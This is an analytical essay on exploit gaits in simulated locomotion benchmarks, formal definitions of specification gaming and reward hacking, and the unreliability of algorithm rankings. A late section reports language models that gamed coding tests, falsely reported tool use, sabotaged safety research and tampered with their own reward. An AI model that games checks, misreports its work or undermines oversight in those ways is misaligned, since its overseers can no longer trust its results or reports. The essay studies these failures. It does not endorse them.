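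Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward on the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a suite for simulated humanoids. Two of the researchers rated videos of the results and judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of reinforcement learning, the researchers then wrote two controllers by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. Since no learning algorithm was involved, the defect must be in the benchmark.

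The scripted controllers are stronger evidence than the nine learned policies. On HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so nearly all the policies looked unnatural, whatever their return. With so few natural gaits to compare, the ratings can't show whether a high return makes an odd gait more likely.

### Whether anyone asked for a natural gait

Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that the task descriptions seldom require a natural gait. The descriptions by Duan and colleagues and the Farama Foundation mainly specify speed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* likewise says that task descriptions usually state what to achieve and leave out much of the "how".

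An unstated condition can still matter. In the same study, a simulated care robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this is enough to cause severe pain.

Naturalness is a poor substitute for such conditions because people disagree about it. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for whether a policy had completed its task, but at only 0.54 for whether it had done so naturally. What looks odd also depends on the task. Random search found peculiar gaits for the humanoid, including walking backwards, but the G1 in *FastDSAC* walked backwards on its operator's command.

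The argument does not need to appeal to naturalness. Its third premise is about evidence of control, and a shove or a slippery floor tests control better than a viewer's impression does. If a goofy gait withstood both, that would count in the benchmark's favour.

### Whether a simplified body should move like an animal

Another reply is that there is no reason to expect these bodies to move like animals. HalfCheetah is two-dimensional, and its joints have idealized motors instead of muscles and tendons. The best gait for such a body may look nothing like a cheetah's.

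In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2016) trained two-dimensional simulated figures to imitate gait cycles, varying whether the controller output torques, muscle activations, target joint angles or target joint speeds. This choice significantly affected the quality of the motion. Target angles, for example, provide some feedback because each joint corrects its own errors between the controller's decisions. Gym's locomotion tasks use plain torques, so some of their awkward gaits may be due to the actuators.

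But Peng and van de Panne found that the choice also affected how robust the policies were. If plain torques make a gait both awkward and fragile, the actuators explain the gait, but it is still no better as evidence of control. The reply also doesn't apply to the G1, because PPO and FastTD3 were used with the same simulated body and the same reward, and the policy trained with PPO walked naturally.

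### The defect as a property of a pairing

Whether a reward is good can depend on which algorithm trains on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* expresses this with a formula that goes back to work by Satinder Singh and colleagues in 2009. The best reward R* is the one that maximizes

E[ F(A_M(R)) ],

where A_M(R) is the policy that algorithm A learns in environment M with reward R, and F measures what the designer actually wants. The reward affects the result only through the algorithm.

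Let R₁ be the G1 reward tuned for PPO and R₂ the one tuned for FastTD3, and let F be fitness for deployment. The four conditions then amount to

F(PPO(R₁)) > F(PPO(R₂)), but F(FastTD3(R₁)) < F(FastTD3(R₂)).

Neither reward is better for both algorithms. R₁ looks like a sound reward for walking when PPO trains on it, and its weakness appears only with FastTD3. Similarly, in the PETS experiments on HalfCheetah, the tuning method with backtracking never progressed beyond running, so a researcher who had used only that method would have had little reason to suspect the reward.

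The scripted humanoids show that a gap can exist before any algorithm finds it. The reward and the environment determine whether a degenerate gait can earn a high return, but some algorithms are more likely to find one than others. P(H | not C) in the odds formula can therefore be close to zero for one algorithm and large for another, so the same score can be good evidence of control for the first and poor evidence for the second.

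A better algorithm doesn't always lead to worse task performance when the reward is flawed. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) describes a study in which participants had a short time to write reward functions for simulated tasks. One group worked with PPO and the other with a new method, HEPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one algorithm. The researchers then trained both algorithms on the 12 rewards, and HEPO did better than PPO on the actual task, even with poorly designed rewards. But HEPO also requires the policy to improve on the task itself, while PPO used only the participants' rewards. Without that requirement, optimizing a flawed reward harder is riskier.

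A bad pairing is a minor problem for someone training a robot. When Seo and colleagues saw the arm movements, they strengthened the penalties and trained again. Benchmark maintainers can't change the reward for each new algorithm, because scores earned under different rewards aren't comparable. They can test the reward on existing algorithms, as the designers of the Control Suite did, but a later algorithm may exploit a gap in the reward that earlier ones didn't, so a benchmark can become defective without any change to its code.

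A benchmark could avoid this by letting researchers train on any reward they like and comparing the policies on a separate, common measure. The follow-up by Seo and colleagues partly does this. Its learning curves for walking show only how well the robot matches the commanded speed, although the algorithms trained on the penalties as well. A robot that kept to the right speed while flailing its arms would still score well on this measure.

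The common measure also becomes a target once researchers use it to choose between rewards or algorithms. Some systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* already select rewards by benchmark score. The researchers expect the gap between score and naturalness to widen as these systems get stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

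## Specification gaming: when an exploit gait counts as a case of it

People can agree on everything the cartwheeling cheetah did and still disagree about whether to call it specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues use the term for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The behaviour therefore has to do well on the objective as written and also miss something that somebody wanted.

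Their everyday example is a student who gets marks for copying another student's homework without learning the material. A student who hands in a blank page also learns nothing, but she isn't gaming the assignment because she gets no marks. Irpan's cheetah on its back is like the blank page if an ordinary run would have earned more. The 50,000-point cartwheel clearly meets the first condition, earning a high reward. Whether it also fails to achieve the intended outcome depends on what somebody wanted, which can't be determined from the return or a video of the gait.

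### One cartwheel, three intentions

Someone who develops learning algorithms may want only a high return. *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, for example, uses return to judge each change in its search notes. The notes record that more exploration helped on HalfCheetah, that every other discount factor tried did worse than 0.99, and that many changes dropped the score to between 1,700 and 1,900. For a developer with this aim, the cartwheel achieves the intended outcome, so it isn't specification gaming.

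The designer of a task usually has something more in mind, but papers word the goal differently. *PerSim* (2021) describes the goal of HalfCheetah as moving the cheetah "as fast as possible", while *RA-PbRL* (2024) describes it as controlling the cheetah "to run forward". The cartwheel achieves the first goal but not the second. The researchers may never have considered the difference, and a one-line description doesn't show how they would judge a cheetah that rolls.

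How researchers respond to a surprising gait can be better evidence, though it is also ambiguous. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* changed the reward for a cheetah that kept turning upside down, which suggests that the researchers wanted it upright. But the stated reason is that the change made the reward more informative for their planner, so they may have cared about the posture only because it interfered with learning.

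A roboticist who uses HalfCheetah's reward to get a gait wants one that a machine can use. A cartwheel at 180 kilometres per hour is useless to her, so it counts as specification gaming.

| Intended outcome | Cartwheel, 50,000 points | Run, 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| High return | Achieves it | Achieves less of it |
| Move as fast as possible | Achieves it | Achieves less of it |
| Run forward | Specification gaming | Achieves it |
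| A gait for a robot | Specification gaming | Depends on whether it works on the robot |

The roboticist's case also shows how broad the definition is. The neural network did well in simulation but barely moved the real spring-legged robot, so it satisfied its specification and missed the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. By their definition, the case would qualify as specification gaming even if the simulated gait looked normal, though most engineers would call it a failure of transfer.

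The same reversal occurs in work on a medical simulator, where a policy chooses insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to reduce the patient's health risk but judged them by the cost of treatment, reasoning that a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest plan. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more. Pan and colleagues count this as reward hacking, the usual name in this literature for exploiting a flawed reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same simulator but treated health as the true goal and cost as the flawed stand-in, so by their standard extra insulin that keeps the patient healthier is a good result.

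### Whether an overflow satisfies the specification

The overflow error that ended some of the runs by Zhang and colleagues doesn't meet the first condition. When a position or speed becomes undefined, so does the reward that depends on it, and an undefined return can't be high. Only the reward earned before the overflow can count as gaming.

In other cases, the score comes from a bug, such as the overflow in Feldt's aircraft-braking experiment. Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane in the Atari game Riverraid for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, so it survived without flying.

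Whether these policies satisfied the specification depends on what counts as the specification. They satisfied the code, but Feldt's solutions did not satisfy the scoring rule he meant to write, which penalized large forces. A strict reader could therefore call the overflow a programming error that search uncovered, and reserve "specification gaming" for solutions that the written rule itself rewards.

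Krakovna and colleagues count exploits of simulator bugs as specification gaming. This is the more useful choice for research on optimizers, because an optimizer works only on the code. The drawback is that if the code is the specification, every policy with a high return satisfies it, so whether a policy is gaming depends entirely on the intended outcome.

Some researchers also distinguish gaming a reward from tampering with the process that produces it, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls this distinction imprecise, because a reward function could itself prohibit tampering if the state recorded its effects. Feldt's overflow is a borderline case. The solution only applied a braking force, which was its job, but the force was so large that it corrupted the number used to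 compute the score.

### Two formal definitions

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each, and let Π be the set of policies under consideration. The two rewards are hackable relative to Π if it contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The two rewards rank the policies π and π′ in opposite order. If R₁ is the reward used in training and R₂ is what the designer wants, then moving from π to π′ improves the policy as measured by R₁ but makes it worse for the designer's purpose.

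Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot's reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, the robot's reward and the owner's form an unhackable pair, because no plan earns the robot more than another while being worth less to the owner. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns the robot one point and cleaning the other two rooms earns it none, although they are worth twice as much to the owner.

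The robot in this example has only eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose their actions at random, unhackable pairs almost disappear. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action:

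J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a,

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of visits. Each policy is a point in the space of visit counts, and each reward slopes across that space like a tilted plane. Unless the two planes slope in the same direction, some small step goes up on one and down on the other. The same holds if one considers only policies that are close to the best under the training reward.

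The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't apply to HalfCheetah. But it suggests that calling a reward "hackable" is a weak criticism, because nearly every reward that leaves something out would qualify. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They mention the cartwheel reported by Zhang and colleagues as an example of how a better optimizer can suddenly produce a different kind of behaviour. Such sudden changes are one of their reasons for comparing arbitrary pairs of policies, since nobody can assume that training ends at the best policy or predict where it will stop.

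Laidlaw and colleagues try to capture a narrower idea. They argue that designers choose a reward because it tracks their goal over the behaviour they have in mind. They represent that behaviour by a base policy, π_base, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulator. A reward R̃ is a reasonable proxy for the true reward R if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

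E[ (R̃(s, a) − m̃)/σ̃ × (R(s, a) − m)/σ ] = r, with r > 0,

where m̃ and m are the average rewards under the base policy and σ̃ and σ their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for R̃ ends up with less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

The correlation requirement rules out rewards that were never proxies for the goal. If someone trains on R̃ = −R, the true reward will fall, but nobody has exploited a proxy. The base policy also provides a threshold, so a policy that is slightly better than the base policy counts as mediocre rather than as a hack.

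Both definitions require two rewards, but a benchmark used only to compare optimizers has one. If R₁ and R₂ are the same function, the condition of Skalse and colleagues becomes J(π) < J(π′) and J(π) > J(π′), which is impossible. Under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, the correlation is 1 whenever the reward varies, and a policy could do worse than the base policy only by scoring lower on the reward it was trained on. If a developer wants only return, then no gait can be reward hacking, even one that depends on a bug, so anyone who calls the cartwheel gaming has to specify a second reward.

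### Two gaits and a second reward

The table compares two hypothetical cheetahs over 1,000 steps. One runs upright at 10 metres per second. The other rolls at 50 metres per second and spends half its steps with its torso more than 90 degrees from upright. With the control cost left out, the first row is the benchmark's return, and the other rows are possible versions of what the task author wanted.

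| | Run | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Return from forward speed | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| One point per upright step | 1,000 | 500 |
| Speed, counted only while upright | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Speed, but the episode ends when the body tips past 90 degrees | 10,000 | Little, because the first turn ends it |

If the true reward is one point per upright step, the pair is hackable, because the roll earns a higher return than the run but a lower true reward. But staying upright is an implausible goal on its own, because a cheetah standing still would also collect 1,000 points.

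A more plausible goal combines speed with a bonus of w points for each upright step. The run then scores 10,000 + 1,000w and the roll scores 50,000 + 500w, so the run is better only if w is above 80. HalfCheetah gives one point per step for each metre per second, so the author would have to value one upright step more than an extra 80 metres per second of speed during that step. With any smaller bonus, the roll scores higher under both this goal and the benchmark's reward, so these two gaits are not evidence of hacking.

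Counting speed only while the body is upright doesn't change the ranking either, because the roll is five times as fast and loses credit for only half its steps. Of these versions, only ending the episode reverses the ranking without an enormous bonus. Someone who objects to the cartwheel at any speed treats running as a rule of the task, like the stroke in a breaststroke race, rather than a quality to trade against speed.

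The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues also requires a base policy. Suppose that under this policy the cheetah runs upright at 10 metres per second for 900 steps and slides on its back at 2 metres per second for the other 100. Speed and uprightness are then perfectly correlated (r = 1), so speed is a perfect proxy. The roll is reward hacking because it has only 500 upright steps, fewer than the base policy's 900.

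If the base policy instead rolls at 50 metres per second during the 100 steps when it isn't upright, the correlation becomes −1. Speed then no longer qualifies as a proxy for staying upright, and the definition doesn't apply. If the base policy never tips over, uprightness doesn't vary, so its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined. Whether the exploit gait counts therefore depends on which base policies the designers had in mind. They probably imagined cheetahs that run or stumble, for which speed is a sensible measure.

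### Whether the search or the policy does the gaming

"Gaming" suggests someone who knows the rules and looks for a way around them. A trained HalfCheetah policy doesn't take the reward as an input, and if the policy is a single matrix, it can't compare a cartwheel with a run. The training algorithm made that comparison by running both kinds of episode and keeping what scored better.

This fits Lambert's view of reinforcement learning as an optimizer with access only to its environment and the actions it can take there. In the Interconnects essay on exploitation, he treats the optimizer as the right level for analysing risk. He writes that a single policy is hard to interpret, but that an algorithm that keeps acting on the world through its policies has the same risks on a larger scale.

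*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues for the same separation by looking at what the policy learns. In the methods it considers, reward is a number that determines how training changes the network, making certain actions more likely in certain situations. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led to that, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it, but doesn't automatically make the robot want reward. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that accompanies it, so if the target is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the target and for reaching red objects.

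Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward over completing the task when it can't do both. A cheetah with a fixed network isn't one, because it would cartwheel as before if someone set every reward to zero after training.

The PETS controller is different because it plans while it acts. If someone replaced the planner's reward with one for moving backwards, the controller would start searching for backward movement at the next step. Part of the search for a loophole therefore takes place in the controller, although the planner searches only over joint torques and only a short way ahead. This doesn't contradict Turner, whose 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy gradients, methods that adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model.

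Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that Turner's conclusion may not hold for capable systems. He argued that if a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should favour that policy over time. Turner had argued that selection for a quantity needn't produce agents that pursue it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and humans mostly pursue other things. Christiano considered this weak evidence, because much more goes on in human brains than a search for high reward. Another commenter, Chris van Merwijk, thought that part of the dispute was about whether to call reward an "objective".

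Christiano's objection doesn't apply to a cheetah controlled by 102 numbers, which can't represent its own training. It could apply to a language model. *Two notions of a goal* covers both cases by distinguishing the success metric used in training from the target states that a trained agent pursues, and notes that the two can diverge once training ends. HalfCheetah's return is a success metric. The simplest policies that score well on it may have no target states.

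For a model-free policy, it is therefore more accurate to say that the optimizer found the exploit and the controller executes it. Whether the gait counts as specification gaming doesn't depend on this distinction, because Krakovna and colleagues define the term by behaviour and don't require a motive.

### What an exploit gait is evidence for

A single exploit gait shows that there is a gap between the specified task and the intended one, and that one optimizer found it. Krakovna and colleagues argue more broadly from such cases that the ability to specify tasks correctly has to keep pace with improving algorithms, or behaviour will move further from what people intended.

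Pan and colleagues trained policies of different strength on the same flawed rewards. They used four simulated settings (traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and Riverraid) and wrote nine flawed rewards, each paired with a true one. They measured strength mainly by network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

In one traffic task, cars controlled by the policy join a motorway from a side road. The true goal is a short average journey time, but the policy is rewarded for a high average speed. This reward seemed reasonable because higher speeds mean shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their own cars on the side road instead. Average speed rose because the motorway traffic no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

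The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the change was as abrupt as this. The type of flaw seems to matter. Harm occurred in one of the four cases where the reward had the right terms with the wrong weights, and in three of the four where it measured the wrong quantity. The ninth reward, which measured speed only near the junction, also did harm. Nine cases are too few to give reliable rates, and the count depends on how one measures strength. A Riverraid reward that penalized jerky movement too lightly is among the four harmless cases, yet longer training on a reward of that kind eventually lowered the true reward.

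Later work suggests that stronger optimization needn't lower the true reward if the policy stays close to known behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed rewards in three of the same settings and penalized them for visiting states and actions that the base policy rarely visits. In the traffic task, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands). Training without the penalty reduced this to −57.38, and training with it raised it to −1.15. The last figure uses the best penalty strength they tried. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way, although the researchers' theory suggests a value.

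Such a penalty would probably have stopped the cartwheel, since a cheetah never runs upside down at 50 metres per second. It would also discourage new and faster ways of running, so an algorithm developer who wants surprising solutions would have little use for it.

Recent evidence on language models is mixed. Anthropic's 2026 alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents states that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. But *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of one of the company's model reports, reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had the lowest rate of cheating on impossible coding problems among the models compared, at 37.5% and 20% in two conditions. Developers work to suppress such behaviour, so comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

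Catalogues of examples are even weaker evidence, because they don't show how many training runs the examples came from. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases by 2020, in a list Lambert jokingly calls a "Hall of Fame", to which the cartwheel now belongs. If those 60 cases came from 6,000 training runs, the rate would be 1%, but if they came from 600,000, it would be 0.01%. The experiment on the Open Ant robot alone involved 2,304 trained policies.

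The cases also reach the list because somebody found them striking. Lambert's post about the cartwheel went viral, whereas nobody posts a video of the cheetahs that kept running under backtracking. This selection can also hide exploits. A gait that looks normal but earns a tenth of its points from a simulator error will never appear in a catalogue, so there could be far more cases than are listed.

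A catalogue can refute a general claim, such as that a simple reward for speed is safe from exploits, and suggest checks for the next designer. Estimating how common exploits are requires fixing the tasks and algorithms in advance and inspecting every run. Pan and colleagues come closer because they report the harmless cases. But they deliberately wrote flawed rewards, so five out of nine isn't the rate for rewards that designers consider correct.

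### From gaits to language models

In his Interconnects essay on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, Lambert describes two periods of over-optimization that came after the one in simulated control, where the environments were brittle. In the first, developers trained chatbots on human preferences, and the weak point was the reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. In the second and newest, programs check whether an answer or an action is correct, and the models become very effective but behave strangely. Outside testers found that o3 falsely reported taking actions. Lambert guesses that training had sometimes rewarded a fake use of a tool as if it were real.

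Some of these failures closely match kinds of gait. Lambert's textbook mentions chatbots that learn to give long, confident answers because these score well without being more helpful. This is a gap in the reward, like the HalfCheetah reward's failure to account for posture. The textbook also mentions models that repeat rare words because of a numerical quirk in the reward model, which is closer to exploiting a simulator error.

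The parallel becomes less exact when a model learns from instructions. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

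Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that honest solutions would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers directly into the code. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually did so nearly 100% of the time. The models from these runs also scored higher on tests of misbehaviour in unrelated situations, such as whether the model would frame a colleague, if they had been trained without the special instruction. Those trained with it scored close to models that had never learned to cheat.

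*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect when models learn from examples. If the training prompt explicitly asks for code that works only on the given tests, the model is less likely to write such code later without being asked. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from the instruction in reinforcement learning.

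Once the developer declares in the instruction that the coding exploit is acceptable, it no longer violates what anyone asked for, so it stops counting as specification gaming. A change in the researchers' intention would reclassify the cheetah's cartwheel in the same way, but the controller's parameters come out the same whatever the researchers call the gait. The language model's prompt is part of its training data, so the instruction can also change the resulting policy.

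A model's stated view of reward hacking seems to matter less. Jose and Stastny also trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Their answers then favoured it, even under challenge. But after learning to cheat, these models misbehaved more than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, with average scores of 0.37 to 0.55 per run compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour that they were meant to break.

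A gait also can't carry over to other tasks. A HalfCheetah policy can't even control the hopper, which has three motors instead of six. A language model, however, carries what it learns from one task to another. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew to be exploitable. In new tasks, the model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy whatever was grading it, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. It appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader.

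This is much closer to the reward optimizer that Turner had thought unlikely. But he had noted that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a language model, which may already have a concept of reward before this training begins. Researchers deliberately exposed the model to exploitable tasks, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. It does mean that some language models, unlike the cheetah's policy, may themselves search for exploits after training.

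## Progress: what a higher score shows about a learning algorithm

Suppose the cartwheel is a perfectly good result and HalfCheetah exists only to test optimizers. A researcher who reports that algorithm A beat algorithm B by 1,000 points still expects A to win again with new random seeds, with equal effort spent tuning both algorithms, and on similar tasks. Researchers have checked these expectations on the locomotion tasks, and the rankings often changed.

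### One hopper in three versions

Voelcker and colleagues tested their requirement that an algorithm that does well on one task should also do well on similar ones. They trained SAC, MBPO and ALM on three versions of the hopper, with 30 random seeds each. MBPO and ALM use SAC to train the policy, so their main addition is a learned model of the environment. They kept the settings from the original papers or from standard code.

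The first version was Gym's hopper, where good results had made all three algorithms well known. The second was the same hopper without early termination. The third was the Control Suite's hopper, which has a different reward and an extra motorized joint in its torso. Because a fall doesn't end the episode in the Control Suite version, a learner that can't yet stand spends most of its steps on the floor without reward.

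| | Gym | Gym without termination | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAC** | Solves the task | Similar return | Struggles |
| **ALM** | As good as SAC or better | Similar return | No reward |
| **MBPO** | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | No reward |

Someone who read only the Gym results would have reason to prefer the model-based algorithms, MBPO and ALM, while someone who read only the Control Suite results would choose SAC. Early termination explains some of MBPO's poor performance on the Control Suite but not ALM's, and moderate tuning didn't fix either algorithm. Another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the Control Suite hopper, so the results don't show that learned models fail there in general.

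A defender of the benchmarks could object that a change in the ranking is no surprise, because the robots and rewards differ. Voelcker and colleagues accept that the sensors and motors differ, but argue that this shouldn't matter so much if both tasks represent hopping. They cite ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where the ranking of image classifiers held up on new test pictures. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers who collected the new pictures tried to copy the original procedure, whereas the Control Suite's designers deliberately wrote a different reward. A closer counterpart to the new pictures would be Gym's hopper with a slightly longer leg.

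The objection helps explain why the ranking changed, but it doesn't justify inferring that an algorithm that does well on Gym's Hopper is good at learning to hop. To find out how far a ranking generalizes, someone would have to change one feature at a time, as the experiment did with termination.

The fourth algorithm, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), gets no reward from the task. It trains a policy to perform a set of skills while a second network, the discriminator, predicts which skill the policy is performing. The policy earns reward when the prediction is correct, so it learns behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In the original paper, which used Gym's hopper, these were dynamic movements that could be reused in later tasks.

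On the Control Suite hopper, almost all the skills Voelcker and colleagues show are static poses, which the hopper reached within the first 50 to 100 steps and then held. The poses were mostly distinct, so DIAYN had met its objective. Voelcker and colleagues attribute the difference from Gym to the lack of early termination, since in Gym the episode ends when the hopper folds up on the floor. But they didn't run DIAYN on Gym's hopper with termination switched off, so the Control Suite hopper's extra joint may have contributed. If DIAYN's inventors had used the Control Suite hopper, readers might have known DIAYN as a way to learn poses.

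### What three runs can hide

A random seed determines the chance events in a training run, such as the noise in each starting pose. Mania and colleagues first compared their random search with other algorithms using the customary three seeds. For each task, they tried a grid of settings and kept the one that reached a target return in the fewest episodes, averaged over those seeds. In this comparison, random search matched or beat much more complicated algorithms on most tasks.

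In later runs of the chosen settings with 100 fresh seeds per task, the search succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only about 20% on Walker2d, where it had looked competitive with three seeds.

Choosing settings by their results on three seeds can produce this kind of disappointment. If a setting succeeds in 20% of runs, it succeeds on three seeds out of three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if a researcher tries 100 settings that are all this unreliable, the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect record is

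1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

The perfect record then reflects the number of settings tried more than the quality of the algorithm.

The odd gaits on Humanoid came from the seeds on which training was slow. At a success rate of 70%, a researcher who ran three seeds would have about a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing only successful runs. She would then overstate the algorithm's reliability and might never see those gaits. HalfCheetah was the task least sensitive to the seed, which is a problem because researchers often use it to study algorithms' sensitivity to seeds.

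### Gains from tuning

Zhang and colleagues raised the return of PETS on HalfCheetah about tenfold by tuning its settings automatically, without inventing a new algorithm. They measured the gain against settings that a human expert had already tuned. On Hopper the improvement was 1.5 to 2 times.

The tenfold gain ended at 50,000 points, so the expert's settings scored about 5,000. Tuned cheetahs that kept running reached around 10,000. Very roughly, faster running accounts for a factor of two and the cartwheel for a factor of five. If Zhang and colleagues had also added a new component to PETS and compared the result with the expert's version, readers could easily have credited the whole gain to the component.

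Much smaller differences in tuning can create a winner. Take two identical algorithms whose return depends on the settings, with a mean of 8,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000 across settings (assuming a normal distribution). One research group tries three settings for the old algorithm and reports the best. It tries 50 for its own:

expected best of 3 = 8,000 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 8,850

expected best of 50 = 8,000 + 2.25 × 1,000 = 10,250.

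The supposedly new algorithm scores 1,400 points higher, even though it is the same algorithm. Mania and colleagues therefore ask whether a fair count of the data an algorithm needs should include the episodes used to test every setting. They also recommend tuning on one set of problems and evaluating on another, because a useful figure should predict how much data a new problem will require.

The PETS settings would have done poorly on such a test. Schedules that changed the settings during training didn't carry over even to new runs of the same task. Zhang and colleagues had expected some of this, since every extra choice is another chance to fit the settings to one particular run. Fixed settings were more robust across runs but didn't transfer between tasks.

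The best settings can also depend on when training stops. For the planner's settings on Hopper, the rank correlation between returns after 100 episodes and after 300 was −0.26, so early rank predicted little about later rank, though this is based on only 11 settings. For the network-training settings on HalfCheetah, the correlation was 0.75. A comparison on a short training budget therefore can't show whether an algorithm tuned for that budget would outperform others on a longer one.

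In recent work on humanoid walking, Seo and colleagues used FastSAC, a version of SAC for large-scale simulation, as a baseline for their FastTD3, but FastSAC's training was unstable. They later added layer normalization to FastSAC, changed how it combines its two estimates of future reward, and retuned its exploration and optimization. FastSAC then slightly outperformed FastTD3 in several walking tasks. Whether these changes amount to tuning or to a new algorithm is partly a matter of taste, but either way, the first comparison didn't show how well SAC could perform.

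### The price of a reliable ranking

More seeds and equal tuning would fix some of these problems, but they take more computing time. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) estimated how much in *Position*. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small classic tasks, about 334,000 times per pairing, and treated the results as the true distribution of performance. They then drew 1,000 mock experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked how often the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value.

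When every task counted equally, the intervals were unreliable below about 100 seeds. Jordan and colleagues also tried weighting the tasks so that no algorithm could come first just because the weights favoured it. This made the intervals wider, and finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more. Highly cited papers have used one, three or five seeds. Jordan and colleagues estimate that the extra computing needed for reliable intervals is at least 20 to 50 times the usual amount.

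Their tasks were much simpler than the MuJoCo ones, so the exact numbers may not transfer. The required number also depends on how close the algorithms are. A common rule of thumb for the runs needed per algorithm, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ when returns have standard deviation σ, is

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)².

With σ = 1,500 points, detecting a difference of 3,000 takes about four runs, and detecting a difference of 500 takes 144. A handful of seeds can therefore be enough for a large improvement on one task, but not for the many published improvements that are small.

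In experiments by Raffin and his co-authors, SAC took 80 minutes on a CPU to train for a million steps of HalfCheetah. At that speed, comparing four algorithms on five tasks with 100 seeds each would take one machine about 111 days, not counting tuning. A laboratory with 100 machines could finish in a little over a day. Mania and colleagues were able to run 100 seeds because their random search needed at least 15 times less computation than competing methods.

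### Asking why an algorithm works

Jordan and colleagues think the main limitation of benchmarks, ahead of cost, is that they show which algorithm did well but not why. They recommend more "scientific testing", their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 91% included benchmark comparisons and 35% included such experiments.

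Their own example is a maze of four rooms with a small reward 10 steps from the start and a larger one 17 steps away. They asked whether methods that encourage exploration improve the policy everywhere or only in places it often visits. Starting episodes in rarely visited places improved the policy across much more of the maze. No method came close to the best possible policy in every location, which gave the researchers a new question.

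Switching off termination in Gym's Hopper is a similar experiment. It shows that MBPO depends on termination, though not which algorithm is best. Someone planning to use MBPO on a robot that can't reset itself after a fall would learn more from this result than from MBPO's rank.

Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the field should stop focusing solely on showing what agents can achieve. His evidence comes from Atari games, where the ranking of the algorithms DQN and Rainbow depends on which games are averaged. Researchers also reported that their method SimPLe beat Rainbow when training data was scarce, but others then showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

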